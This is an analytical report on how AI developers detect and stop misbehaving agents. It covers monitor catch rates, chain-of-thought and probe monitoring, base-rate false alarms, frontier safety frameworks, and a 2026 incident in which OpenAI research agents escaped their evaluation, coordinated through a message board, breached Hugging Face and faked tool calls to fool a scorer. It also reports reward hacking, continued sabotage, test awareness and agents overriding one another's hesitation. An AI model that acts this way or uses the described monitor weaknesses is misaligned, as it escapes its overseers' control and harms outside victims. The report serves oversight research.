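The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice a model acting out of control. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI. The criticism is fair to the monitoring at that time, but Anthropic has since fixed part of the problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier in its riskier training environments and wider monitoring that covers most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

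### Axios's figures for Opus 4.6

Axios gives a much bleaker account of the monitoring of Opus 4.6, reporting that it caught 50% of malicious behavior. Axios also reports that Anthropic ran ten monitoring trials on 40 specially designed attacks, and that half of the attacks were never caught and only eight were caught every time.

These numbers don't match any of the four February tests, where catch rates were 91% or higher. Axios may have used a later version of the report. METR (2026) reviewed versions dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March one. Both accounts could also be correct, because harder attacks lower the catch rate.

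If Axios's figures all come from one test, the 50% overstates how reliably the monitoring catches attacks. It caught 20 attacks at least once in ten trials, but caught 12 of them only some of the time. The average chance of catching an attack in a single trial was therefore between 23% and 47%. A real attack happens once, so the single-trial figure is closer to what an engineer on call can expect.

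### OpenAI's test in hindsight

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This may well be true, since the company has the agents' records and can test its monitors on them. The claim is still weaker evidence than an alarm during a real breach would be.

The people running such a test already know what they are looking for. OpenAI acknowledges that its reviews became better at recognizing this kind of behavior "with the benefit of hindsight". A monitor improved by studying one breach should find that breach, but the next one may look different.

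The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff every ten minutes would have paged them before the breach too, but by then they would have been ignoring it. Replaying old records doesn't test how staff would respond to a page. In late June, on-call staff investigated a real alert about agents in the same type of evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A stronger test would freeze the monitor's settings, then run it on new activity for several weeks. Testers would stage attacks without warning the responders, count every alarm, and time the response. Anthropic's experiment with five staged attacks in a day's traffic is a small step in this direction, although it tested software and not people.

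OpenAI also replayed records of the breach through a safeguard called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need special permission before the agent can take them. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This test was also done in hindsight, but auto-review has the advantage that it can block an action before it happens, without waiting for a person to respond.

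### What written reasoning reveals

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model is monitorable to the extent that a reader can tell from this text what the model is doing. OpenAI found that when models tried to trick the software that graded them, their written reasoning was highly explicit about it.

In its April report, Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general, and that it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It defends the narrower claim that complicated tasks need long sequences of reasoning, and that models are much worse at such reasoning when they can't write it down.

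Without written reasoning, Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the math problems that take a person roughly three minutes, even with the problem repeated five times in its instructions. This is some evidence that an elaborate plan should leave traces in a model's written reasoning, although a simple act, such as doing slightly worse work on purpose, might leave none.

The margin may also be shrinking. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which models must complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one, earlier models almost never succeeded undetected when they wrote long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic also discovered that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring software in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful attempts. A model trained this way could learn to write reasoning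 that earns a good score instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview. A company that relies on chain-of-thought alarms should probably remeasure its catch rate for every new model.

### Evaluations inform the next decision

Evaluations are periodic, so they suit decisions about release and the next training run better than emergencies. For example, an outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a record of AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. This result is a good reason to monitor the model more closely before giving it research work, but it isn't an ongoing incident that an engineer could stop.

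Evaluations also miss concerning behavior. Anthropic says that when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally, it was unaware of the level of risk the model posed. The most concerning behavior in that early period appeared during employees' real work, not in the evaluations.

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes a test and may behave differently because of it, may explain such misses. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the Opus 4.6 assessment. The reviewers expect that models can tell Anthropic's artificial scenarios from real work, and they list minor misbehavior that the assessment failed to catch. They still agree that the overall risk was very low, but they base part of their confidence on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident.

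Anthropic tried to measure how recognizing a test affects Mythos Preview's behavior. Researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, then ran the tests again. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The result suggests that test awareness hides some bad behavior. Anthropic has no direct evidence that suppressing these patterns would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, so it is still unclear whether test awareness also hides the worst behavior.

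Another way to test an evaluation is to train a model to misbehave on purpose and see whether auditors notice. Anthropic's results are mixed:

- A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to undermine the company, and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones.
- An automated audit with no human help found the odd behavior in seven of ten models that had instructions to behave strangely.
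- A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four models trained to be subtly misaligned. It also found concerning behavior, to a lesser degree, in all four of the ordinary models used for comparison.
- In the most recent exercise, auditors missed a model that put flaws into code only under conditions that their audit didn't reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behavior.

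The last result gives someone reading the log at night a reason not to dismiss an alarm just because the model passed its evaluations. A failed evaluation is more useful to that person, because it makes later alarms about the same model more likely to be true.

### What an internal pattern says about intent

The small classifier behind an interpretability tripwire is usually called a probe. It is attractive for an emergency stop because it can run while the model is producing its answer and might raise the alarm before the model acts. But the catch rates Anthropic published in February and April are for monitors that read text, so they don't measure how well a tripwire performs.

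The harder problem is interpreting a probe's alarm. If the probe was trained on recordings of a model's internal activity while it deceived on instruction, an alarm shows only that the current activity resembles those recordings. The model could be planning to deceive its user, but it could also be summarizing a fraud case, writing dialogue for a dishonest character, or warning the user about a scam.

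Researchers can learn more by changing the pattern and seeing whether the behavior changes too, as Anthropic did with test recognition. If it does, the pattern probably helps to produce the behavior. Even then, a momentary pattern isn't what people usually mean by intent, which is closer to a goal that the model would pursue in other situations.

Under Anthropic's definition, as quoted by thezvi, a computation can be misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, but that understanding might require interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". A tripwire therefore gives responders a reason to look closer, but they can't use it to determine what the model is trying to do. If the tripwire doesn't fire, the model could still be misaligned, because the probe recognizes only patterns like those it was trained on.

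Developers can also ruin a tripwire by training the model to avoid setting it off, because the model may keep the behavior but stop producing the pattern the tripwire detects. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against monitors that read their internal activity.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behavior it looks for is rare. Suppose one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous runs and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

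In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous runs that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

*p* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The figures in the example are invented, and the false-alarm rate may be too low. At a rate of 1%, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's monitors flag, only about 0.09% of alarms would be true.

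In August, Anthropic searched for past incidents by scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again, so the first stage flagged more than two million transcripts for each one. Stopping a run at every such flag would not have been sensible.

A second check can help greatly, depending on how good it is and how independent it is of the first. The table continues the invented example of 10 million runs, 100 of them dangerous.

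| Checks that must agree | Dangerous runs caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Monitor and a filter that keeps 80% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Two equally good, independent monitors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two equally good monitors, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

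The filter's figures roughly match those of Anthropic's second stage, which kept four of five staged attacks and discarded 95% of all flags. Requiring monitors to agree always means missing more dangerous runs. With two independent monitors, the company misses 19 instead of 10.

The last row of the table is the most worrying because two monitors built from related models and given the same text are likely to misclassify the same harmless activity. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's February monitor and its filter, for example, were both Claude models. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as a network log showing that the agent contacted a forbidden address.

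An alarm's reliability depends just as much on how common the behavior is. If only one run in a million were dangerous, an alarm raised by both independent monitors would be right 45% of the time instead of 89%. Alarms are more reliable during hazardous tests, where dangerous behavior is more common. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave several models internet access and switched off normal safeguards. In ten of 122 runs, the models acted against real targets on the live internet. At that rate, a single alarm from the monitor in the example would be right about 99% of the time.

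### Which signals could justify which stop

With the invented costs used earlier, stopping a workload was worthwhile if the alarm was at least 1% likely to be true. A single monitor alarm during ordinary work is slightly less likely than that to be true, so it makes sense to hold the agent's next action for a few minutes while a second check runs. In a test of hacking ability with some safeguards off, the same alarm should end the run automatically.

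An alarm that survives a filter like Anthropic's easily justifies a workload stop. At 13%, it also exceeds the 9% threshold for a model stop, but stopping every use of a model makes sense only if the problem extends beyond one job. Similar alarms from unrelated jobs would be evidence of that. A serious evaluation result can also justify a model stop, or a delay to the next training run, because there is usually time to check the result first. A probe alarm without supporting evidence should lead to closer monitoring or a short hold.

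Before using network isolation, responders should want both the monitor's alarm and a record of the agent reaching a machine it had no permission to contact. The record is a different kind of evidence from the monitor's reading of the text, and isolation interrupts the recorded activity.

Two independent alarms that are 89% likely to be true narrowly fail to justify shutting down a facility straight away. The threshold for a shutdown was 50%, but it rose to about 91% when a smaller stop would probably work. The catch rates and false-alarm rates are too uncertain for anyone to rely on a difference of two percentage points. The engineer should end the job first. If the agents keep acting afterwards, a night manager at a data center can understand that ending the job didn't stop them, without knowing how to read a chain of thought.

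## What incidents show about warnings and stops

Tests show how often a monitor raises an alarm, but not what people do in response. The best evidence on that comes from the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI has published a dated account of the warnings its staff received and the stops they ordered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found when they examined part of the record. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

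### Three warnings before the breach

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents in these training runs were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

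OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or report that anything was stopped.

The second warning came on June 27, when a security tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before, but responders apparently didn't discover this until July 5.

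The on-call staff's advice looks wrong even without hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so a scan could look like part of the exercise, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the responders had already confirmed that this alarm was true. Under the threshold rule, they only had to judge how much harm the agents could do, and they presumably thought it was very little. The agents had demonstrably left their assigned area, however, and with the invented costs used earlier, a 1% chance of a serious attack was enough to justify ending a run.

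On July 4, the agents generated so much activity that the server failed. Staff restoring it the next day found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on July 6. They also reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

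This repaired the server quickly and competently, but it contained misbehaving agents for less than a day after the evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8 and had a new message board by 16:01.

The rebuild had erased the old board only as a side effect. OpenAI's staff had by then discovered the board twice, in May and in June, but the leaders responsible for the response had not heard about either discovery.

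The agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The repair closed one route out, but the model still tended to look for others. A stop on June 27 would have had the same weakness if staff had fixed the server and restarted the run. OpenAI in effect tried that approach with its pause in early July, and gained very little time. A restart should have waited until someone had explained why the agents were behaving this way.

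| Warning | Who had it | What they did | Time until agents first obtained Hugging Face's production secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No stop reported | About 46 days |
| June 27: alert about network scanning | On-call response staff | Traced it to an evaluation and advised against a stop | About two weeks |
| July 5: administrator-level compromise | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the server, then resumed evaluations | 5 days 9 hours |

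The May warning never reached the people who ran the later response. The June warning reached responders but did not lead to a decision to act. By July 5, people with authority had an alarm and acted on it, but they treated the agents' behavior as a software flaw.

### The breach set off no alarm at OpenAI

Agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11. At 16:07, one of them ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters. Stopping the agents within eleven hours of the first theft would have prevented most of the intrusion. Even a fairly slow escalation chain could have done that, but nobody at OpenAI knew the intrusion was happening.

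Hugging Face itself ended the intrusion on July 13 by cutting off the agents' access. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and explains that the company detected and analyzed it largely with its own AI. As Perez points out, the company stopped the attack without knowing where it came from.

According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to get the agents locked out of a customer's rented computing environment, which they were using as a base. In this case, the victim of the misbehavior took evidence of it to a cloud operator.

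Losing access to one target didn't stop the agents. When their stolen credentials stopped working, some assumed the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. Between July 13 and July 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 on July 19, a security tool finally raised an alert about unusual requests on that network from accounts connected with the package server. Nothing at first linked the alert to Hugging Face.

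Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about 205 hours after agents had obtained the first secrets. About 199 of those hours had passed before the alert sounded. An earlier alarm, or action on one of the three earlier warnings, would have helped Hugging Face, but a faster way to halt agents would have made almost no difference.

OpenAI then had to work out what its agents had done. On July 17, it had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation.

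The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing records, three days after OpenAI first made contact. The victim of an attack may have evidence that the developer lacks, so people outside the company also need a way to use the escalation chain. A security team at another firm should be able to reach someone who can check whether the developer's agents are responsible.

### Ten days of stops

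Agents compromised OpenAI's own systems during the five and a half hours between the July 19 alert and the first stop. At 14:43, they stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs, an agent solved an exercise.

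Under the targets OpenAI has since adopted, a pause would have come by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. But responders can meet those targets only if they know what to pause. This alert showed odd account activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym only later.

| When | What OpenAI did | Level of stop | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 19, 17:37 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | Workload | 5 hours 34 minutes |
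| First hours of July 20 | Ended six pods (groups of running programs) that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts | Workload, with cleanup | From about 12 hours |
| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and at first denied research workloads all outbound network access | Workload and network | About 1 day |
| By July 23 | Reported all workloads on the model family shut down and the weights locked | Model | About 4 days |
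| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it | Model | About 6 days |
| July 29 | Shut down a leftover checkpoint from the same family | Model | About 10 days |

The last three rows are hard to reconcile. If every workload using the model family had ended by July 23, there should have been little left to stop on July 25. The derived models may account for the difference, but OpenAI doesn't explain it. The leftover checkpoint shows that stopping a model depends on having a complete list of its copies and the models derived from it, which should be drawn up before an emergency.

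None of these stops cut power to a building, which would have been a poor remedy here. During a separate run on July 19, agents based on a different model regained administrator access using keys and program code that earlier agents had left on the package server. Cutting the power would have halted the running agents but left those files on the disks for later agents to find. Because the smaller stops eventually worked, the case doesn't show whether an operator would have cut the power if those stops had failed.

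### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now in public use.

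Within hours of finding one another, the agents could generate the answer to any exercise without solving it. They kept going because they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained the answer, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The investigators' account also shows why stopping one agent would have achieved little. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to another agent that had the same exercise and a larger budget. This second agent then coordinated work by hundreds of others. Some agents also left behind small programs that sent information to the board after the agents' runs had ended. To stop an effort like this, responders have to end the whole group of runs and delete what the agents have stored.

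Agents could also overcome each other's hesitation far faster than people could respond. In an example from OpenAI, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems recognized that it had no authorization and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's current rule gives responders 30 minutes just to decide whether an alarm is false.

Something at OpenAI may have accidentally halted most of the attack a week before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' software had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents hadn't been discussing their budgets running out soon, but the investigators don't know what the process was.

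For anyone who must act on a log, the most troubling finding is that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests. These seemed aimed at deceiving the automated scorer, not people, and the agents did not alter their written reasoning.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one Wijk and colleagues read. But Wijk and colleagues believe that a model checking for cheating would probably have read the same sort of transcript they did. Until OpenAI clarifies which record its monitors read, responders should compare an agent's transcript with a record the agent can't reach, such as network traffic logged on another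 machine.

Wijk and colleagues could do little to check OpenAI's account of its own decisions. OpenAI limited their work to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of the three warnings and of every stop after July 19 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Much of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but it may still be incomplete.

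There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught these agents making a number of errors. They didn't catch them lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A company investigating a live alarm at this scale would face the same difficulty with much less time.

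Cotra told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be more capable in six months. The failed repair of early July supports her view, since the agents took less than two days to get past a server that specialists had just rebuilt.

### What the press reported and OpenAI left out

The first press timelines made the incident look shorter than it was. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarizes reporting by Reuters, TIME and Bloomberg from before OpenAI published its findings. Reuters dated the first escape attempts to July 9, which would have left OpenAI two days to notice them before the breach. OpenAI's own report dates the first unauthorized internet access to May, which on this point makes the company look worse than the press coverage did. The early coverage also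 counted three models, where later reports identify two, and said the agents used what they stole to improve their results.

Other claims remain unconfirmed. Reuters reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions, and that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said the coverage contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples.

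Reuters' sources also said that models under evaluation ran on a system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. OpenAI has since largely confirmed this, acknowledging that its monitoring of written reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads. That gap probably explains why a team of people made the late-May sighting, while ordinary security and monitoring tools raised the June and July alerts.

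Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasizes the warnings of May and June and concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI admits only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's own evidence supports a stronger admission, because a signal did trigger a response on June 27, and the responders let the run continue.

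Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents, or the examples of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account, by contrast, included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

Other omissions matter more to the question of who could have stopped the agents. OpenAI hasn't explained the June 27 advice or said whether the on-call staff consulted anyone senior. It also hasn't said who approved the restart on July 7, or what that person knew. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, so outsiders may get answers that way.

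### How other stops in 2026 began

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller training runs and evaluations, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, although it had stopped all training of one research model in July.

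Accounts of the cause differ. The Stack presents the pause as a way to correct the mistakes behind the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that specific incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to both the breach and preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Evidence about a model's abilities takes time to gather and discuss, so this was a planned slowdown in which nobody had to interrupt an attack in progress.

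Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations that summer. It had searched old records after the events at OpenAI and only then learned that its models had hacked real websites, so a competitor's incident apparently prompted it to act. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, Axios reports. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had withdrawn two models from all users because of a US export-control order, without any alarm of its own.

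On September 20, OpenAI halted a training run in which its monitor had detected a model contacting an outside chatbot. Of the halts, this one comes closest to the intended sequence. It is better evidence for monitoring than a replay of old records because the monitor was processing live activity and a real stop followed. However, it is a single success, and OpenAI needed no outside help because the workload was inside its own systems.

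The Decoder also mentions that, by the day before the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI had halted another internal deployment that had escaped its test environment. Evidently someone could recognize an escape and stop it. Comparing the two responses might show why one warning led to a stop and the others didn't, but OpenAI's technical report on the breach doesn't compare them.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

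A handful of incidents at two or three developers can't show how common such failures are. In the broadest attempt to measure this, Perez studied 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

The two language models coded the reports using rules that Perez had fixed beforehand, so he could not adjust the categories after seeing the results. Using models from two laboratories guards against errors that only one of them makes, but not against errors they share.

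Perez places missing authority mostly in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and missing technical means mostly in cases of physical harm or autonomous agents. This split is plausible. A platform can usually take down a fraudulent video, but it may have no duty to do so, and the victim may have no power to make it. The right of an owner to stop a vehicle or an autonomous agent is rarely in doubt, but there may be no control that works in time.

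The share of all AI incidents without a stop is probably lower than 80%. People report incidents that cause harm, and a system that someone halts early often causes none. Nobody knows how many incidents staff stopped without reporting them, but if there were hypothetically 1,000 in addition to the 1,213 Perez kept, the share without a stop would fall from 80% to about 44%.

The public record also contains little about what happens inside companies. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system requires a judgment about events that didn't occur, and news reports rarely include enough information to make it. Early reports can also mislead, as they did with the Hugging Face breach. Someone coding that incident from the July coverage alone would have wrongly dated the first escape attempts to July, and would not have known about the advice on June 27 or the agents that stopped without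 explanation on July 12.

That breach also fits poorly into Perez's two kinds of missing element. OpenAI owned the evaluation, so it had the authority to end it. It had at least some of the technical means, since on July 19 its responders began shutting down the runs within hours of an alert. On June 27, it lacked someone who thought the agents' behavior was serious enough to stop.

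## What developers have committed to do when an alarm sounds

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff confirmed that an alarm was true but let the run continue. A written rule could have settled in advance whether to stop it. Developers publish two kinds of document that might contain such a rule: frontier safety frameworks, which set a company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, and incident response plans, which assign people jobs for when something has already gone wrong. The frameworks are better known, but they mostly govern decisions other than whether to stop a run after an alarm.

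### Capability thresholds and triggers

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first company began piloting one that September. The paper counts twelve such policies. They typically rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

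Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal commitment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If measured risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the developer pauses development or release until they do. METR lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready among the common elements of developers' safety policies.

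This commitment depends on what a model *can* do. Researchers test the model, compare the results with the threshold, and advise managers on whether to train or release it. An emergency stop for misbehavior would respond to what a running copy *is* doing, and somebody would have to act within minutes. Crossing a threshold doesn't mean a model will misbehave, and a model far below every threshold can still attack another company's server.

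OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused far less harm than that. A developer could therefore fully comply with a framework of this kind and still have no written duty to stop agents that are scanning its network.

According to Fortune, OpenAI had committed to pause development of any model that reached its Critical threshold. In August, it began to suspect that its Astra model had reached that threshold, and many Astra jobs stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whereas it required monitoring of other models only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. The stricter monitoring makes sense under the threshold rule, because a more capable model can do more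 damage, so weaker evidence should be enough to stop it.

On November 30, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under that limit, a company that couldn't trust its alarms would have to fix them before building anything more capable.

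It is difficult to measure when a model has reached the limit. OpenAI favors combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to press coverage of OpenAI's proposal, outsiders also can't verify the values the company has published. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

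### Six questions for OpenAI's rules

The table compares two sets of OpenAI's commitments on six questions that a useful rule for a live alarm has to answer. The first is the incident-response section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The second is the monitoring rules the company announced in August 2026, after the breach.

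| Question | *Frontier Governance Framework*, incident-response section | August 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which signal starts a response? | Automated monitoring, staff reports, user feedback, regulators, the press, or a review of activity | For a page: a monitor's finding that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary |
| Who is told? | "Appropriate" internal teams | Safety, security and research staff, at any hour |
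| Who decides? | Response teams, "if necessary" | Whoever answers the page may end the experiment |
| How fast? | No time given | An alert within 30 minutes as a goal; a pause expected if staff can't dismiss the alarm within another 30 |
| Which level of stop? | None named | Workload stop |
| Does it mention the data-center operator or a drill? | Neither | Neither |

In May, OpenAI had already promised to assess an incident, judge its severity and contain it. An engineer could not have told from this whether to end a run. The framework refers to a fuller internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which may have been more specific.

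The framework also covers less than its title suggests. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases where they might get around oversight. It may therefore not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and it can be unclear which plan covers misbehaving agents. The June 27 alert came from a security tool, but the problem it had found was in how a model behaved. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the breach that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security, and that recognizing it may take specialists from several teams. A security engineer who traces a scan to an approved hacking test has explained the scan, but an alignment researcher looking at the same evidence might have asked why the agents were leaving one another notes.

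The framework is better than the August rules in that it accepts warnings from outside the company, through support tickets and reporting forms that a victim such as Hugging Face could use. But a support ticket is a slow way to report an attack in progress, and OpenAI doesn't say how quickly it will respond to one.

### What the half-hour rule asks of staff

OpenAI's August system works in stages. In the first, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. This stage is an interpretability tripwire, but its score is used only to select what to examine more closely. When a classifier flags something, increasingly powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

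When a flag indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within half an hour that the flag is a false positive.

This wording changes the question staff have to answer. On June 27, the responders asked whether the agents were dangerous enough to stop, and decided they weren't. Under the August rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false. They had just confirmed it, so the rule would have called for a pause even if they thought the agents were harmless.

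The rule may not have applied, because OpenAI describes it as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from security tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would also have caught the July agents, but future agents might show up only in a network log. The same half-hour limit should therefore apply once responders trace a security alert to a model.

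The rule suits a workload stop well. Suppose 13% of pages are true, as in the earlier example of a monitor with a filter, and a needless pause costs the invented $2 million. Of 100 pages, 87 would be false. If staff could clear 70 of those within half an hour, they would order 17 needless pauses, costing $34 million. Wrongly clearing one true alarm would cost $200 million, as much as 100 needless pauses. With costs like these, OpenAI is right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue.

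OpenAI's rule would be a bad one for a data hall, because the operator would have to cut the power whenever a tenant's engineers failed to rule out an attack. Engineers may well be unable to rule out an alarm in half an hour even if it is only 13% likely to be true, which is far below the 50% threshold for a facility shutdown in the same example. An operator would need a different trigger, which the August rules don't include.

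The rule also leaves staff some discretion. OpenAI "expects" a pause and gives responders "the option" to end an experiment. It doesn't say what happens if the security team wants to stop and the research team doesn't. Fortune says the procedures call for an immediate pause once the half hour is up, which is slightly firmer than OpenAI's wording.

### One hour against thirteen

In July, agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrative access in several clusters. Even if a monitor had taken almost 12 hours to notice the first command, and staff had then used the full hour that OpenAI's targets now allow, the pause would have come before the agents had gained all of that access.

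But much of the damage came early. OpenAI's timeline includes several steps that agents finished in less than an hour:

- On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights on the company's package server at 20:15. They had created one administrator account by 20:28 and another by 20:37.
- On July 9, agents found leaked login details for an outside storage service at 18:14. At 18:59, they uploaded the first of the files they would use in later attacks.

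If an alarm had sounded at the start of either sequence and staff had taken the full hour, the pause would have come after the last step. Pausing within an hour can limit how far an intrusion spreads, but stopping the first few steps requires controls that automatically block an action or stop the agent.

The hour also excludes any time the automated investigators need before OpenAI's monitoring surfaces a concern, because OpenAI starts counting only then. The 30-minute alert is a goal, so OpenAI could miss it without breaking a promise.

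### In force and promised

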